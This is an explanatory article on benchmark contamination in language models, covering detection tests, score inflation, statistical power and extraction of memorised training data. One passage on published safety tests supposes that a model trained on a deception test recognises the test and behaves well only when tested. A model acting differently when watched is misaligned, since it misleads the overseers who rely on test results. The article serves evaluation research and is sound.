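Completion tests depend heavily on exact wording. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected maths problems that four open models could complete word for word, then reworded them, translated them into French or made small edits. The completion test flagged only 3% to 19% of the altered problems, although the models had presumably seen the originals. The test would probably also fail if the model had seen only a paraphrase and the tester used the original wording.

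He and colleagues' own method requires access to the model's weights. It tracks how early the model settles on an answer, which tends to happen sooner on memorised problems. On Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged 63% of the reworded problems and 2% of clean ones. But when they trained a model on a set of problems 32 times, the method flagged at most 45% of them, even though the model could complete 79% word for word.

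### Comparing scores on old and new questions

A developer may care less about whether the model saw a benchmark than about whether the model's score is inflated. The developer can test this directly by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty and checking whether the model scores lower on them.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems to match GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, without any help from language models. The new set, called GSM1k, was a close match. People asked to pick the new problem out of a group of five were right 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing, and people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones in 15 minutes. The worst models nevertheless scored about 8% lower on the new problems. Models from the Phi and Mistral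 families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

A drop of this kind measures how much a score is inflated, not whether the model saw the questions. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the company had cleaned the data for that model alone. They suspected that Mistral Large had also seen GSM8K problems but was good enough at maths to solve new ones just as well. A developer who found no drop could reasonably trust the score, but could not conclude that the benchmark was absent from the training data.

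New questions are rarely matched this carefully, and a score can drop simply because they are harder. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, use other models to correct for this. They define contamination by its effect:

inflation = score on the public benchmark − score predicted from the new questions

To make the prediction, the tester runs a group of reference models on both sets of questions and fits a curve relating the two scores. In Dekoninck and colleagues' illustration, a model scores 60% on the new questions and 72% on the public benchmark. Reference models that score 60% on the new questions typically score 37% on the public benchmark, which is evidently harder, so the estimated inflation is 35 percentage points. Subtracting 60% from 72% would have given an estimate of only 12 points.

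The tester can use reworded versions of the original questions or entirely new ones. New questions detected inflated scores more reliably in tests by Dekoninck and colleagues, who deliberately contaminated 61 models. New questions exposed the inflation in 60 of them. Reworded questions exposed it in 41 of the 46 models that had trained on the exact wording, and cannot be expected to work on models that trained on rewordings. Among 20 well-known models, reworded questions revealed no inflation, while new questions revealed five cases of between 3 and 8 points, including Llama 3 70B on ARC and Mistral 7B on GSM8K. Training on a benchmark question evidently often helps a model answer a paraphrase of it too.

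ConStat has two main weaknesses. If the reference models also saw the benchmark, it measures only how much more the tested model's score is inflated than theirs. If the new questions differ in format, a model's strengths can look like contamination. When Dekoninck and colleagues compared GSM8K with a multiple-choice maths benchmark, ConStat estimated that the GSM8K score of Microsoft's Phi-2 was inflated by 39 points. They attributed this to the format, because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning and the other benchmark required an immediate answer.

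Rewording can also make a question easier or harder. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o reword questions about long documents. On one benchmark, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 83% to 50%, which looks like contamination, but Phi-4's rose from 63% to 80%. Contamination cannot explain a rise, so a fall on the same questions is hard to interpret without comparing several other models.

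*CleanScore* (2026) describes a text-only version of this comparison, using forms of each question that people wrote independently and that require the same answer and reasoning. It also estimates how much a mismatch between the forms could affect the result. According to the paper, finding no gap between the forms rules out inflation tied to the public wording, but is much weaker evidence against contamination in general, because the model may have learned the answer in a way that carries over to every wording.

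The latest comparison suggests that score inflation matters less for choosing between models than for judging how good one model is. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) tested 47 public models on original questions, rewordings and newly generated equivalents. Contamination raised most models' scores by similar amounts, so it rarely changed their ranking. The developer of the medical helpline could therefore put some trust in a benchmark's ranking of the two base models, although the study found exceptions. But if the developer requires a model to answer at least 85% of medical questions correctly, an unsuitable model could pass because of its inflated score, even if contamination raised every model's score equally.

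To check that, the developer could write new medical questions, but would need many of them. Suppose a model scores 78% on the public benchmark and 70% on 200 new questions. The standard error of the second figure is about 3 points, so the true drop could be considerably smaller or larger than 8 points. The developer should also run a few other models on the new questions, because if they all drop by 8 points, the new questions are probably just harder.

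### Contamination in reasoning models

Contamination is harder to detect in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Suppliers usually make these models by fine-tuning a model on worked solutions and then applying reinforcement learning. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) contaminated models at different points in this process and tried ten detection methods on them.

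In the first experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary training data plus half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked solutions from a stronger model. They left out the other half to serve as non-members. At this point, some tests separated the two halves fairly well. Plain loss had an AUC of 0.75, and a version of LiRA reached 0.89.

Wang and colleagues then briefly trained the model on clean questions with reinforcement learning. The AUC fell to 0.61 for loss and 0.80 for LiRA. With more reinforcement learning, the AUCs for loss and Min-K% fell almost to 0.5. Forgetting does not explain the drop, because the model still scored 5 points higher on the benchmarks than a clean model given the same reinforcement learning.

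They trace the effect to clipping, which limits how much any one answer can change the model during reinforcement learning. They argue that clipping helps the model become more confident on questions it had not seen, which closes the gap that the tests rely on. When they switched clipping off, the AUC for loss fell by only about 0.02 instead of 0.14. Many forms of reinforcement learning use clipping, so a supplier could hide earlier contamination without intending to.

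Detection was even less successful in the second experiment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four models that could already reason well, using only benchmark questions with worked reasoning as the last stage of training. Average scores rose by 3 to 12 points, but LiRA's AUC was between 0.52 and 0.66, and most other methods did about as well as guessing.

There are two likely reasons. First, the tester has the questions and final answers but not the reasoning that the model trained on, so the tests have to score whatever reasoning the model writes. Second, the models' confidence rose about as much on the unseen half of the benchmark as on the half they had trained on. Wang and colleagues think the models had learned how to solve that kind of problem instead of memorising particular solutions. If so, part of the gain may be real skill at similar problems, and only testing the models on new questions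 could show how much.

These experiments simulate a supplier training on a benchmark late in development, by mistake or to raise its leaderboard rank. They provide less evidence about questions that a web crawler happened to collect for pretraining. But most models that developers can now buy have gone through reinforcement learning, so developers can conclude little from a weak result on a memory-based test.

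### Translated benchmarks

A supplier that searches its corpus for English benchmark questions will not find Arabic translations of them, and most contamination tests will miss them too. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on MMLU's English training questions and Arabic translations of none, 10%, 50% or all of its test questions, then gave the models the test in English.

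All four models improved as the share of translated questions rose. With all the translations, Mistral's accuracy rose from 57.7% to 69.0%, and Llama's from 33.2% to 43.1%. Yet Min-K%++ had an AUC below 0.5 for every model. TS-Guessing gave a clear signal only for Llama, which often reproduced the answer's original position after the options were reordered.

None of the conditions added Arabic questions from outside the test, so some of the improvement may have come from extra practice with exam questions. On a second benchmark, where the model finds the answer in a passage, results were mixed and Mistral's score collapsed.

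Abbas and colleagues suggest checking whether a model gives the same answer in English, Arabic and French. In three of the four models, agreement generally increased after training on the translations. In Qwen, it rose from 9% to 80% when the training data included half of the translations. But agreement changed little in Mistral, the model whose accuracy improved most. A capable model should also give the same answer in each language because it knows the answer, so Abbas and colleagues do not treat agreement as proof of exposure.

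### How much does exposure raise a score?

Comparing a contaminated model with a clean one is difficult because the two usually differ in other ways. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids this problem by using 2,048 invented database and programming tasks. Each offers four plausible values, and nothing in the task reveals which is correct. Singh trained two adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour) for each type of task and gave each adapter the answers to a different half of the tasks, so for every task, one version of the model saw the answer and the other did not.

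Without exposure to the answers, the models scored about 25%, as expected from guessing. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points. The gain was almost the same when Singh reworded the tasks, so rewording a benchmark would have removed almost none of the inflation. When Singh changed the structure of the underlying database or program but kept the problem the same, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points.

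Other experiments produced gains of similar size:

| Experiment | What the models trained on | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Singh | Answers to invented coding tasks | 3.2 to 10.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, before reinforcement learning | Benchmark questions with worked solutions | 7.4 to 8.8 |
| Wang and colleagues, existing reasoning models | Benchmark questions with worked reasoning | 2.7 to 11.8 |
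| Abbas and colleagues | Arabic translations of all MMLU test questions | 2.8 to 11.3 |

Subtracting 3 to 12 points from a suspicious score would not reliably correct it, because the gain depends on how the model was trained on the benchmark. All of these experiments used fine-tuning, which concentrates training on a small amount of data. Singh repeated each record 32 times and then reduced the adapters' strength to between 28% and 44%. Different settings would have given different gains.

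The effect of pretraining data could be much smaller. Oren and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single copy of a benchmark hardly affected the score. The effect can also be much larger. In an experiment described by He and colleagues, training on paraphrased MMLU questions raised Llama 2's score from about 50% to nearly 89%. The gain also depends on the starting score, because a model that already gets 95% right can gain at most 5 points.

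### When a laboratory gives up on a benchmark

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software, and laboratories had routinely reported scores on it. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it no longer considered the benchmark a good measure of the best models. It called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

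The top score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It examined 27.6% of the tasks, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The benchmark's other problem was that models had trained on its tasks and their solutions.

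The two problems can make each other worse. If a faulty test accepts only solutions that resemble the original programmer's, a model that has memorized the original has an advantage over one that writes a different but equally good solution. A higher score could then partly reflect more memorization.

OpenAI later also audited SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. A developer who switches to a new benchmark to avoid contamination still has to check that its questions and answers are sound.

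### Published safety tests

OpenAI uses evaluations to track progress and to decide whether a model is safe to release. It warns in its audit of SWE-bench Pro that flawed evaluations can misrepresent a safety case. Contamination could make a model look safer or less safe than it is, depending on what the test measures.

A published test might use questions about dangerous viruses to measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon. If the model had memorised the answers, it would seem more dangerous than it is, and the supplier might restrict it unnecessarily. Training on a test of deception is likely to cause the opposite and more serious error of making an unsafe model look safe. For example, a tester might put the model in charge of a fictional company's accounts and check whether it hides a mistake. A model trained on descriptions of the test could recognise the scenario and report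 the mistake, yet behave differently in a situation that was not in its training data.

None of the experiments above shows that a commercial model was trained on a particular safety test. They used tests of maths, coding, reading and general knowledge. Some commercial models can recite a benchmark's canary string, but that is weak evidence that even that benchmark was in their training data.

Order and completion tests would also miss cases where a model learned what a safety test checks for from descriptions of the test rather than from the test file. Researchers who publish a safety test usually describe how it works, and journalists and bloggers may discuss the results.

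A developer can check whether training on a benchmark affected a model's results by writing new scenarios that test the same behaviour with different characters, settings and wording. If the model hides mistakes in 2% of the published scenarios and 20% of the new ones, and other models show no such difference, its result on the published scenarios is probably misleading. Similar results on both sets would be less informative, because the model might recognise the new scenarios as tests too.

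## What does it mean when a test finds nothing?

A test may find no sign of a benchmark because the benchmark was absent from the training data, or because the test was too weak to detect it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a supplier trained its model on a benchmark, and a test with a 5% false positive rate returns "not seen". If the test has a power of 80%, the chance falls to 17%. If its power is 10%, the chance falls only to 49%. Weak tests accounted for many of the misses among the 335 results that Zarzecki and colleagues collected.

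*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) works out how much contamination a test could have detected. A tester needs to know this before drawing any conclusion from a negative result.

### How a partly seen benchmark differs from a clean one

Suppose the model saw a fraction *α* of a benchmark's items. The tester measures something about each of *m* items, such as its loss or whether the model can complete it. Measurements on unseen items follow one distribution, *P*<sub>0</sub>, and measurements on seen items follow another, *P*<sub>1</sub>. An item picked at random then follows a mixture of the two:

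*Q* = (1 − *α*) × *P*<sub>0</sub> + *α* × *P*<sub>1</sub>

If the benchmark is clean, *α* is zero and every measurement comes from *P*<sub>0</sub>. The tester has to judge whether the *m* measurements came from *Q* or from *P*<sub>0</sub>, which is harder the more alike *P*<sub>0</sub> and *P*<sub>1</sub> are. Shihab and colleagues measure the difference between them with *ρ*:

*ρ*² = average of (*r* − 1)² over unseen items

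Here *r* is the likelihood of a measurement for a seen item divided by its likelihood for an unseen one. If training leaves no trace, *r* is always 1 and *ρ* is 0.

For example, suppose a model completes 10% of unseen questions word for word and 25% of seen ones. Then *r* is 2.5 for a completed question and 0.75/0.90, or 0.83, for any other. This gives *ρ*² = 0.10 × 1.5² + 0.90 × 0.17² = 0.25, so *ρ* is 0.5.

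With 1,000 questions, the tester should expect about 100 completions if the benchmark is clean and 115 if the model was trained on a tenth of it. But the number for a clean benchmark varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. The difference of 15 completions is about 1.6 standard deviations, which equals *α* × *ρ* × √*m*. A test with a 5% false positive rate reports contamination only when the difference exceeds about 1.64 standard deviations, so it would miss this contamination slightly more than half the time.

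A cleverer test could not do much better with the same measurements. Shihab and colleagues prove that any test with a false positive rate of *τ* satisfies

power ≤ *τ* + ½ × √((1 + *α*²*ρ*²)<sup>*m*</sup> − 1)

If the model in the example saw only 1% of the questions, no test of 1,000 completions could have power above 13%. When *α* × *ρ* × √*m* is close to zero, every test's power is close to its false positive rate. To detect a share half as large, a tester needs roughly four times as many items. If *ρ* is zero, adding items doesn't help. For a long random canary, *ρ* is enormous because a model that never saw the canary would almost never produce it, so a single recitation is enough.

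The mathematics is older than language models. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, derived the limit for a very general class of mixtures, and Shihab and colleagues claim only to have applied such results to contamination. The limit also depends on what the tester measures, so a better score or deeper access to the model can raise *ρ*. (The number of samples sets a similar limit when a tester looks for toxic text in a model's free output.)

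### How many items does a test need?

Calculating *ρ* requires both distributions in full. A detector's efficacy, *e*, needs only averages and a standard deviation:

*e* = |mean score of seen items − mean score of unseen items| / standard deviation of unseen items' scores

Efficacy is never larger than *ρ*. In the example, it is (0.25 − 0.10)/0.30, or 0.5. For a test that compares average scores, with a 5% false positive rate and 80% power, the number of items needed is approximately

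*m* = (2.486 / (*α* × *e*))²

The 2.486 is the sum of 1.645, which keeps false positives to 5%, and 0.841, which raises the power from 50% to 80%. With an efficacy of 0.5, the tester needs about 2,500 items if the model was trained on a tenth of the benchmark, and about 250,000 if it was trained on a hundredth. Few benchmarks have anywhere near 250,000 items.

The formula also gives the smallest share that a test of a given size can reliably detect. Shihab and colleagues calculated these values:

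| Efficacy | 100 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | none | none | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | nearly 100% | 45% | 32% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1.00 | 25% | 11% | 8% | 4% |

"None" means that the test would be too weak even if the model had seen every item. With 1,000 items and an efficacy of 0.5, a negative result is good evidence only against exposure above roughly 16%. The model in the earlier example would get 60% of a benchmark right without having seen it. Exposure to 16% of the questions would raise its score by about 6 points, so the test could miss a fairly large inflation.

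These figures assume that the tester knows the average score of unseen items precisely. If the tester estimates it from *n* reference items, *m* in the formula becomes 1/(1/*m* + 1/*n*). A comparison of 1,000 benchmark questions with 1,000 unseen ones therefore has the sensitivity shown in the 500-item column, and the smallest detectable share rises from 16% to 22%.

Real scores often have an efficacy well below 0.5 on pretraining data. When Wang and colleagues repeated their checkpoint experiment on OLMo 7B, the best of five scores had an AUC of 0.521. If the scores of seen and unseen items follow bell curves of equal width, this AUC corresponds to an efficacy of about 0.07, and a tester would need about 110,000 items to detect exposure to a tenth of a benchmark.

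Text is much easier to detect when it was repeated in the training data. *Hubble* (2025) planted MMLU questions and other texts in pretraining data, chose the number of copies at random, and trained models from scratch. On an 8-billion-parameter model, Min-K%++ had an AUC of 0.58 for questions that appeared once, 0.73 for those that appeared four times, and 0.94 for those that appeared sixteen times. By the same conversion, a tester would need about 7,600 items to detect exposure to a tenth of the benchmark if each seen question appeared once, and about 800 if each appeared four times.

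### Did the predictions hold?

Shihab and colleagues tested these ideas on small open models, using five scores that included loss, zlib and Min-K%. They measured how well each score worked on one group of items, predicted how often a test would detect various levels of exposure, and compared the predictions with results on other items.

Efficacy predicted the power curves well. Across six combinations of model and text, the predictions for the best score explained 83% to 98% of the variation in power, with an average error of 3 to 11 percentage points. But the seen and unseen texts came from different collections, and a classifier that used only the text told them apart with an AUC of about 0.95. So although the experiment supports using efficacy to predict power, it can't show that the scores detected training.

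For a fairer trial, they randomly split collections of Wikipedia or news text and trained models further on one half, with four copies of each item. Nine of 12 combinations passed their checks, and in all nine the planning formula recommended too few items. It recommended between 14 and 72 items to detect 20% exposure with 80% power, but the actual power was between 1% and 74%. The recommended number was typically about 59% of the number needed.

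Changes in efficacy don't seem to explain most of the failure. In earlier trials of the same kind, efficacy differed by a factor of at most 1.35 between the two groups of items, yet the formula still missed its target. Shihab and colleagues suspect that it missed because it assumes averages follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for a few dozen items, and because their test was stricter than its nominal 5%. They did not separate the two causes. The formula may work better for weak scores, which need more items. In a separate experiment, it gave sample sizes of 208 to 371 items, and the test reached 80% power at sizes within a factor of two of those.

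They also tried simulation, in which a tester repeatedly draws items from the first group, runs the actual test on them, and increases the number of items until the test detects contamination often enough. The recommended numbers gave a power of 79% to 92% in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, the simulation never reached the target, so it gave no recommendation, while the formula recommended 22 items, which gave a power of 1%.

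Shihab and colleagues also devised a guaranteed lower bound on *α*, the share of the benchmark that the model saw. The guarantee holds for any score between 0 and 1, but it requires wide safety margins, which add up to about 0.17 with 512 benchmark items and 250 unseen ones. The average scores of seen and unseen items differed by at most 0.26, so exposure to a fifth of the items would shift the benchmark's average by at most about 0.05. The bound never rose above zero in any of the six original combinations. To certify exposure of 10% to 20%, a tester would need between 3,500 and 79,000 items in each group. A tester could trust a positive bound, but can't conclude anything from a bound of zero at normal benchmark sizes.

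### Verbatim, paraphrased, shuffled and answer-only exposure

How well a test works also depends on the form in which the model saw the benchmark. Shihab and colleagues continued training a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on ordinary text mixed with questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. In most versions of the experiment, they added four copies each of 200 questions and held back another 200. They ran each version five times, and each time they also trained a matching model on the same ordinary text without the questions.

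They measured how much lower the loss was on the added questions than on the held-back ones, then subtracted the same difference in the matching model. The results below are in standard deviations, averaged over the five runs. The last column shows the output of the planning formula when these results are used as efficacies.

| What the model saw | Effect of exposure | Items needed if it saw a tenth |
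|---|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 | about 600 |
| Paraphrased question, same answer | 0.70 | about 1,300 |
| Question with its words shuffled | 0.44 | about 3,200 |
| Answer only | −0.01 | no detectable signal |

The order was the same in all five runs. But the paraphrase version used only 138 questions, because the others had no paraphrase that passed the quality checks. Some of the difference between exact and paraphrased exposure could therefore come from the amount of training. The differences between neighbouring rows were also not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

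The answer-only result shows why the matching models were necessary. Without them, exposure to the answers would have appeared to have an effect of 0.19. The matching models never saw the answers but showed the same difference, so it came from the further training on ordinary text.

Training data can leave a trace in a model's loss without raising its score. In *Hubble*, models that saw paraphrases of MMLU questions during pretraining did not learn to answer the original questions. However, in an experiment that He and colleagues described, fine-tuning on paraphrases greatly improved Llama 2's score.

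A test can also find nothing because the model has forgotten the text. When the *Hubble* researchers planted texts only in the first quarter of training, the final 1-billion-parameter model had not memorised them. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that even 12 repetitions of a benchmark question can stop affecting accuracy significantly if enough other training follows. Missing forgotten questions matters little to a developer who only wants to know whether to trust a score, but it would mislead one who wants to know what data the supplier collected.

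### Checks before reading a negative result

Shihab and colleagues require several checks before anyone interprets a result. The table also lists who can run each check on a model whose training data is secret.

| Check | What the tester needs to find | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching text | A classifier that sees only the text cannot separate the benchmark from the reference items | Anyone with both sets |
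| Independent items | Enough separate questions, counting rewordings and repeated samples of a question as one | Anyone with the items |
| False positive rate | The test rarely returns "seen" for items the model has not seen | Anyone with enough unseen items and access to the model |
| Stable unseen scores | Unseen items score the same whether or not the model trained on other benchmark items | Someone with matched clean and contaminated models |
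| Stable scores at different exposures | Seen and unseen items each score the same whatever share of the benchmark the model saw | Someone who can vary the exposure |
| Efficacy | Known seen items score differently enough from unseen ones | Someone who knows what the model saw |

When a check fails, the test can miss real contamination as well as report contamination that isn't there. If the reference questions are easier than the benchmark, their lower loss can cancel out the effect of training. If a tester asks 100 questions in ten wordings each and counts them as 1,000 items, the smallest detectable share at an efficacy of 0.5 appears to be 16% but is really about 50%. The contaminated reasoning models would probably have failed the check on unseen scores, because their confidence rose about as much on questions they had not seen as on those they had.

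A tester can check the false positive rate without any known members by splitting the reference set at random and comparing the halves. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) recommends doing this about twenty times and reporting the smallest number of copies that the test could reliably detect. Braun's method, which examines a model's internal activity, found nothing in models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated with one or two copies of a benchmark. So a negative result can be wrong even when the method has access to the model's weights.

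Outsiders who have no text known to be in the training data can partly make up for this by trying the test on famous passages, which the model has almost certainly seen. If the test finds nothing there either, its other negative results are not evidence that a text was left out of training. Lau and colleagues' test had this problem on DeepSeek-V3, which scored lower on Wikipedia than on text from 2026, written after the model was released.

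Success on famous passages is much less informative. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted exact copies of sentences in the training data of OLMo 2. For a 1-billion-parameter model, loss had an AUC of 0.83 on famous lines, which typically appeared about 1,200 times. On sentences from the middle of novels, the AUC was between 0.57 and 0.66 and did not improve as the number of copies rose from one to 999. A test could therefore recognise the opening of *Pride and Prejudice* and still miss most of a benchmark. Nik Khah also began every batch of searches with a phrase known to be in the corpus, because a search that fails for technical reasons looks the same as one that finds no copies.

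For a closed model, usually only the supplier can measure efficacy properly. An outside developer can take a range of values from open models and check how much the conclusion changes across it. For example, if a test of 1,000 questions finds nothing and its efficacy is plausibly between 0.1 and 0.5, the smallest exposure it would reliably have detected is between 16% and 79% of the benchmark.

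## What does it prove when a model reproduces a text word for word?

If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage that was not in the prompt and that it could not look up, its training data almost certainly contained that passage or something very close to it. Short or predictable passages are harder to interpret, since a capable model can often predict them without having seen them. Failure to extract a passage reveals very little about whether the model trained on it, because models can reproduce only a small part of their training data.

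### With and without a known beginning

A tester who already has a text can give the model the beginning and see whether it produces the rest. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a string *s* extractable with *k* tokens of context if the model outputs *s* when given some *k*-token prefix *p* that comes directly before *s* in the training data. The model must use greedy decoding, which means always picking the most likely next token. Suppose the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model continues "My phone number is" with the right digits, the number is extractable with four words of context. Tests that have a model finish a benchmark question work the same way.

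Extraction is also possible without a known prefix. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) defines a training text as extractable if someone without access to the training data can find a prompt that makes the model output it. The tester might feed the model random scraps of web text and look through its output. Only this kind of extraction can find data that nobody thought to look for.

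The tester then has to distinguish training data from text that the model made up. For a closed model, this usually means searching the web or a large public corpus for an exact match. A memorised document that isn't in either will look made up.

### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

The first large demonstration was on GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated 600,000 passages and ranked them with six scores, including loss, zlib compression and comparisons with smaller models. They picked 1,800 passages to check by web search, and OpenAI helped compare these with the training data. They found 604 different memorised examples.

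The best combination of generation method and score selected 100 passages, of which 67 were memorised. That score, zlib, does little better than guessing on most ordinary documents, but it worked here because the task was only to pick out the most heavily memorised passages from the model's own output.

Much of the recovered text was news, log files and licences. But GPT-2 also produced the usernames of six people from a chat that appeared in a single training document, and an 87-character random string that appeared ten times, all in one document. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 for about 12 passes over its data, so the model was more likely to memorize rare text than it would have been after a single pass.

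Three years later, Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 different passages from ChatGPT for $200, the longest over 4,000 characters. They counted a passage only if at least 50 tokens in a row exactly matched something in nine terabytes of public web text. They chose that length after checking news articles written later than the web text. Apart from quotations, these articles shared no more than 25 tokens in a row with the web text, and the researchers doubled that number to be safe. The attack was specific to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

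The model's chat training had hidden its memorised text without removing it, so a simpler method had found almost none. With that method, only 0.02% of the tokens the model generated belonged to a matching 50-token run, compared with 0.85% for a related OpenAI model without the chat training.

Even on a base model with no such training, extraction misses most of what the model can recite if the prompts don't include the beginnings of the passages. In one sample of passages from the Pile, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo could complete 5,010 when given their beginnings. Nasr and colleagues generated several hundred billion tokens from the model without using those beginnings and found only 1,799 of the 5,010, along with 618 passages that the first test had missed.

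### How many attempts does it take?

Most models don't use greedy decoding in normal use. They pick each token partly at random, so a passage may come out on one attempt and not on the next. If one attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The term (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> is the chance that all *n* attempts fail. If *q* is 0.001, the chance of at least one success is about 1% in ten attempts, 63% in 1,000, and 95% in 3,000. Ten failed attempts are therefore weak evidence that the passage is absent.

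*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) proposed this way of measuring extraction. One of its examples shows why a single greedy attempt can mislead. Given the first 50 tokens of a training passage, Pythia 12B got the next 36 right. The model ranked the correct next token second, so greedy decoding chose the wrong one and never got back to the original. With random sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole 50-token ending, or about one in six attempts.

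A tester who has log-probabilities for the passage's tokens can calculate *q* without generating any text, by adjusting the token probabilities for the sampling settings and multiplying them together. On 10,000 emails from the Pile, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, while the probabilistic measure eventually reached 9.0%. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.1% and 16.1%.

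The ranking of two models can also depend on the decoding method. Pythia 1B leaked more of the emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but fewer under sampling. Hayes and colleagues point out that anyone who measured only greedy extraction would have misjudged which model was riskier.

### What makes a passage easier to extract

Repeating a text in the training data raises *q*. One document in GPT-2's training data listed the same web addresses repeatedly, some more often than others. When prompted with the part the addresses shared, the full-sized model produced, in 10,000 attempts, every address that appeared at least 33 times in the document and none that appeared 17 times or fewer.

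Larger models also recite more. The smallest GPT-2 model produced none of those addresses under the same conditions. In the 2022 study, which used a sample weighted towards repeated text, a model ten times as large completed about 19 percentage points more of the passages. Carlini and colleagues checked whether larger models were simply better at guessing by giving the same prefixes to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. It completed about 6%, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

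Models also reproduce more text when given a longer prefix. The largest GPT-Neo model completed 33% of the sample after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. Even a few extra words can make a difference. GPT-2 gave 25 correct digits of pi after "3.14159" and 799 after "pi is 3.14159".

The formula also works for diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* that *q* generally rises with the number of steps, so a tester would also need to know that number.

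### Books in four production models

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, January 2026) reports attempts to recover 13 books from four commercial models that were current in mid-2025. The researchers supplied a short piece of each book's opening, and the model had to produce the rest.

Exact matching is too strict for a whole book, because one changed word would break the match. Their measure, near-verbatim recall, works as follows:

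1. Find runs of words that appear in both the book and the model's output, in the same order.
2. Join runs separated by no more than two words, then discard anything shorter than 20 words.
3. Join what remains across gaps of up to ten words, then discard anything shorter than 100 words.
4. Divide the number of matching words left by the number of words in the book.

The measure counts matching runs of 60 and 70 words separated by one changed word as a match of 130 words, but it does not count a run of 70 words on its own. It therefore misses some copying, but is unlikely to count a coincidence.

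These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But in most of the experiments on books still in copyright, the models produced 10% or less of the text, even though the researchers had mainly chosen books that another model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorised heavily. A small share can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced came to about 3,700 words.

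Ahmed and colleagues decline to rank the models, because they used different settings for each one and usually report a single run. Reading the table as a ranking would be misleading for GPT-4.1, whose 4.0% is low partly because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. When the researchers tried each chapter separately, they recovered more text.

They also tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and recovered nothing. This is some evidence that the method doesn't produce matches by chance. But they also recovered nothing from *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel that was in a widely used collection of pirated books. The models may well have trained on that one, and the results don't distinguish it from the novel published after their cutoffs.

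### Comparing with text the model cannot have seen

A single novel is a weak control. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that every claim of extraction needs a matched comparison, in which the tester runs the same procedure on similar text that the model cannot have seen.

In the simplest case, a prompt contains a passage and asks the model to repeat it. OLMo 2 32B does this equally well for passages inside and outside its training data, so success shows only that the model can copy. A less obvious case is a published method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. On Llama 2 13B, it succeeded both on a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and on a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model was trained, so success with this method does not by itself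 show that the model memorised the sentence.

For passages from a large collection, they calculate a p-value by ranking the passage's score among the scores of control passages the model hasn't seen, much as Oren and colleagues ranked a benchmark's published order among shuffled ones. The score can be *q* or whether the model produced the ending. With 5,000 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 0.02%. The false positive rate is guaranteed only if the controls are a fair match for the passage.

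They applied this to OLMo 2 32B and Wikipedia, giving the model 50 tokens of each passage and using greedy decoding:

| Length of ending | Seen passages completed exactly | False positive rate, from unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

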